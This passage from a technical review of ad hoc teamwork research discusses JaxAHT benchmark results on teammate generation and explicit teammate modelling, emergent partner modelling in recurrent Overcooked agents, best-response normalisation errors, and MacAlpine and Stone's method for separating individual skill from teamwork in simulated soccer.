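Among the methods for generating teammates, ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi did best overall, and each came first in at least one task. BRDiv and L-BRDiv produced some of the test teammates but missed the top three, while ROTATE produced none, so producing test teammates did not decide a method's ranking. The researchers were surprised by how well Fictitious Co-Play did, since its limitations had motivated several of the newer methods. They suggest that earlier comparisons may have controlled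 computation less strictly.

### When explicit teammate modeling helped

The benchmark also compared two agents that explicitly model their teammates, LIAM and MeLIBA, with an agent trained with PPO alone. All three had a memory of the game so far, so the PPO agent could also adapt to its teammate. Each trained with one population from Fictitious Co-Play and one from CoMeDi.

| Game | Result |
| --- | --- |
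| Level-based foraging, both grids | All three performed similarly |
| Overcooked, both kitchens | MeLIBA did substantially better than the other two, and LIAM beat PPO in Cramped Room |
| Mini Hanabi | LIAM and MeLIBA did markedly worse than PPO |

The paper's text reports that MeLIBA leads in Overcooked with both training populations, but a figure caption links the benefit of teammate modeling to the more varied CoMeDi population.

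JaxAHT attributes the pattern to roles. In Overcooked, an agent may have to carry onions when paired with one cook and deliver dishes when paired with another, so its best response changes sharply with the teammate. The paper argues that such responses are hard to learn without a separate description of the teammate. It suggests that in the other games the PPO agent's memory may be enough, and that the additional training objective can interfere with learning to earn reward.

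The benchmark does not test this explanation, because Overcooked differs from foraging and Hanabi in many ways besides roles, including its rules, its rewards and what each player can see. A more direct test would use one kitchen and vary how much the cooks need to specialize, for example by opening or closing a passage between the onions and the serving counter. If roles are the cause, MeLIBA's lead should grow as the cooks need to specialize more.

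### Partner models without a separate module

Some experimental evidence supports the suggestion that a memory can be enough. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained Overcooked agents with a recurrent network and no objective except reward. The partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent had an extra action that told its partner which job to do, so it could earn more reward by finding out what each partner was good at.

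In five kitchens, this agent did better than an agent without a memory and an agent trained with a single partner. It also tended to give partners the job they were faster at. In another test, the partner's strengths and weaknesses switched halfway through the game. Soup production recovered, and the agent moved its partner to the other job.

The researchers then used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal numbers. At the start of a game, the probes predicted the partner's speed from the agent's memory no better than chance, but their accuracy improved as the game went on. They were less accurate for an agent that had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't assign them jobs. Accuracy for this agent was even lower than for the agent trained with a single partner.

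A probe shows that the memory contains information about the partner, but not that the agent uses it. Even an agent trained with only one partner might record how quickly soup appears, which would reveal a new partner's speed. The job assignments are better evidence of use, and it would be better still to change the part of the memory that encodes speed and check whether the assignments change.

The test partners were also close to the training partners. They used the same policies for the two jobs and differed in how many steps they waited between actions. Training used waits of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 steps, and the test used 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. In terms of a type library, the agent estimated two adjustable parameters of a familiar type. The experiment does not show that memory alone is enough to recognize a new convention.

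These results only partly support JaxAHT's explanation. Mon-Williams and colleagues found emergent partner modeling in Overcooked, where MeLIBA's explicit model gave it a large advantage over PPO. The memory may be good enough to estimate speeds but not to learn responses to specialized cooks. Applying the same probes to the PPO, LIAM and MeLIBA agents in all five JaxAHT tasks would show whether PPO lacks information about its partner in Overcooked or has it but doesn't use it.

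### When an agent beats the estimated best response

By definition, no agent can earn more than the best response, so a normalized return above 1 means that the estimate of the best response's return is too low or that the agent was lucky. Some agents in the JaxAHT benchmark scored above 1 despite careful estimates. The researchers trained a PPO agent with each teammate for 10 million steps, paired every teammate with all of these agents, and took the highest return. For some hand-written foraging programs, they could write an optimal partner instead.

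JaxAHT suggests that the agents benefited from practice with many teammates, since a single teammate may be hard to learn from. Training time could also explain some of the difference, because the agents in the benchmark trained for at least 30 million steps. Training some best responses for longer, and starting others from an agent that already cooperates well, would help separate the two explanations.

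An estimate that is too low raises every agent's score with that teammate by the same factor, but it can change the order of their means. Suppose the best responses to teammates F and G both earn 10, but the estimate for F is only 8:

| Agent | Return with F | Return with G | True normalized mean | Mean with the wrong estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V | 9 | 6 | 0.750 | 0.863 |
| W | 6 | 9.5 | 0.775 | 0.850 |

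The wrong estimate puts V ahead of W because each point earned with F counts as 0.125 instead of 0.1. Such errors are probably largest with teammates that are hard to learn to play with, so scores may look best with those teammates.

For its final comparison, JaxAHT raised the estimate for each teammate to the highest return any agent had achieved with that teammate. This reduces the error, but it makes the scores depend on which agents took part. If a later agent sets a new highest return with a teammate, every other agent's normalized return with that teammate falls. Taking the highest of several noisy averages can also push the estimate too high. For example, if 12 agents all have a true average return of 9 and each measured average has a standard error of 0.3, the highest will be about 9.5.

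Underestimating the best response can also affect training. For example, it may cause ROTATE to miss a teammate that exposes a weakness in the agent.

### Separating teamwork from skill

Normalization corrects for the teammate's ability but not for the agent's own. A robot that walks faster will score higher with most teammates, even if it cooperates badly. In *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, MacAlpine and Stone (2017) tried to separate individual skill from teamwork in simulated humanoid soccer. In a drop-in challenge, players from different laboratories form teams, and each player's score is its average goal difference over all its games. Players from teams that did well in the main competition usually did well in the drop-in challenge too, which suggests that the scores largely reflected individual skill.

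To estimate skill, MacAlpine and Stone let teams made up entirely of copies of one player play against each other. With N different players and K players per team, they calculate

skill(a) = Σ relSkill(a, b) / [K(N − 1)]

teamwork(a) = drop-in result(a) − skill(a)

where relSkill(a, b) is the average goal difference between a team of a's copies and a team of b's, and the sum runs over all other players b. The division by K reflects that a is only one of K players on a mixed team.

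They tested the measure with ten players that combined five maximum walking speeds with normal or deliberately poor teamwork. A normal player goes to the ball only if it is the closest on its team, while a player with poor teamwork goes even when an unknown teammate is closer. In 1,260 games, some of the results were:

| Player | Skill | Drop-in result | Teamwork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed, normal | 0.183 | 0.204 | 0.021 |
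| Full speed, poor teamwork | 0.183 | 0.109 | −0.074 |
| 80% speed, normal | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 60% speed, normal | −0.174 | −0.055 | 0.119 |
| 60% speed, poor teamwork | −0.174 | −0.196 | −0.022 |

The fast player with poor teamwork had a better drop-in result than the normal player at 80% speed, but a worse teamwork score. All five normal players ranked above all five with poor teamwork on that score, but the smallest gap between the two groups was only 0.035 goals per game, and MacAlpine and Stone give no confidence intervals.

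The measure favors weak players. When MacAlpine and Stone included a normal player slowed to 40% speed, its teamwork score was 0.440, while the normal player at full speed scored 0.004. Presumably a team of very slow copies loses heavily, but a single slow player on a mixed team does less damage because its teammates make up for it. To correct this bias, the researchers add reference players with the same teamwork but different speeds. They fit a curve to the reference players' scores to estimate the bias at each skill level, then subtract that estimate from every player's score.

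They applied the corrected measure to ten teams' players from the 2015 competition. Adding five reference players made 378,378 games possible. They played 1,000 and predicted the rest with a model that estimates each player's strength and the effect of each pair of teammates and opponents. Their own university's player came first for teamwork. They observed that it deliberately avoids running into teammates, while most of the players with low uncorrected scores got in their teammates' way.

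The correction can affect a player's final score more than the measurement does. HfutEngine3D had the highest uncorrected teamwork score of the ten players, 0.654, but came eighth after the correction, with −0.446. Its skill fell in a wide gap between the two slowest reference players, where the fitted curve gave a larger bias than at either of them. A straight line between the two would have given a corrected score of about −0.12. More reference players in that range would reduce the uncertainty.

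The skill estimate also includes how well copies of a player work together, as MacAlpine and Stone acknowledge. A player with excellent private signals would do very well in a team of copies but lose that advantage among strangers, so it would get a low teamwork score even if it never hindered its teammates. That score is reasonable as a measure of how much a player depends on familiar partners, but less reasonable as a measure of how much it helps strangers.

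### What to include in a report of results

Readers should be able to recalculate the scores and see what produced them. For this they need:

- The agent's raw return with every test teammate, along with the best-response estimate and a random player's return. If someone later finds a better response, readers can then correct the old scores.
- The training method and number of steps behind each best-response estimate, and a list of the teammates with which any agent exceeded it.
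- The normalized mean with the weights used, and the worst case measured in new games.
- Results for agents that know the true type, have to infer it, or lack it, and for the same agent without a teammate model. When researchers remove a type, they should also name the relatives they removed with it.
- How often the agent identified teammates that were in its library.
- The number of settings tried for each method, the training steps per trial, and the sources of the validation teammates.
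- The number of training seeds and test games, and whether the confidence intervals allow for a different choice of teammates.
- For players that differ in speed or strength, a separate measure of individual skill.
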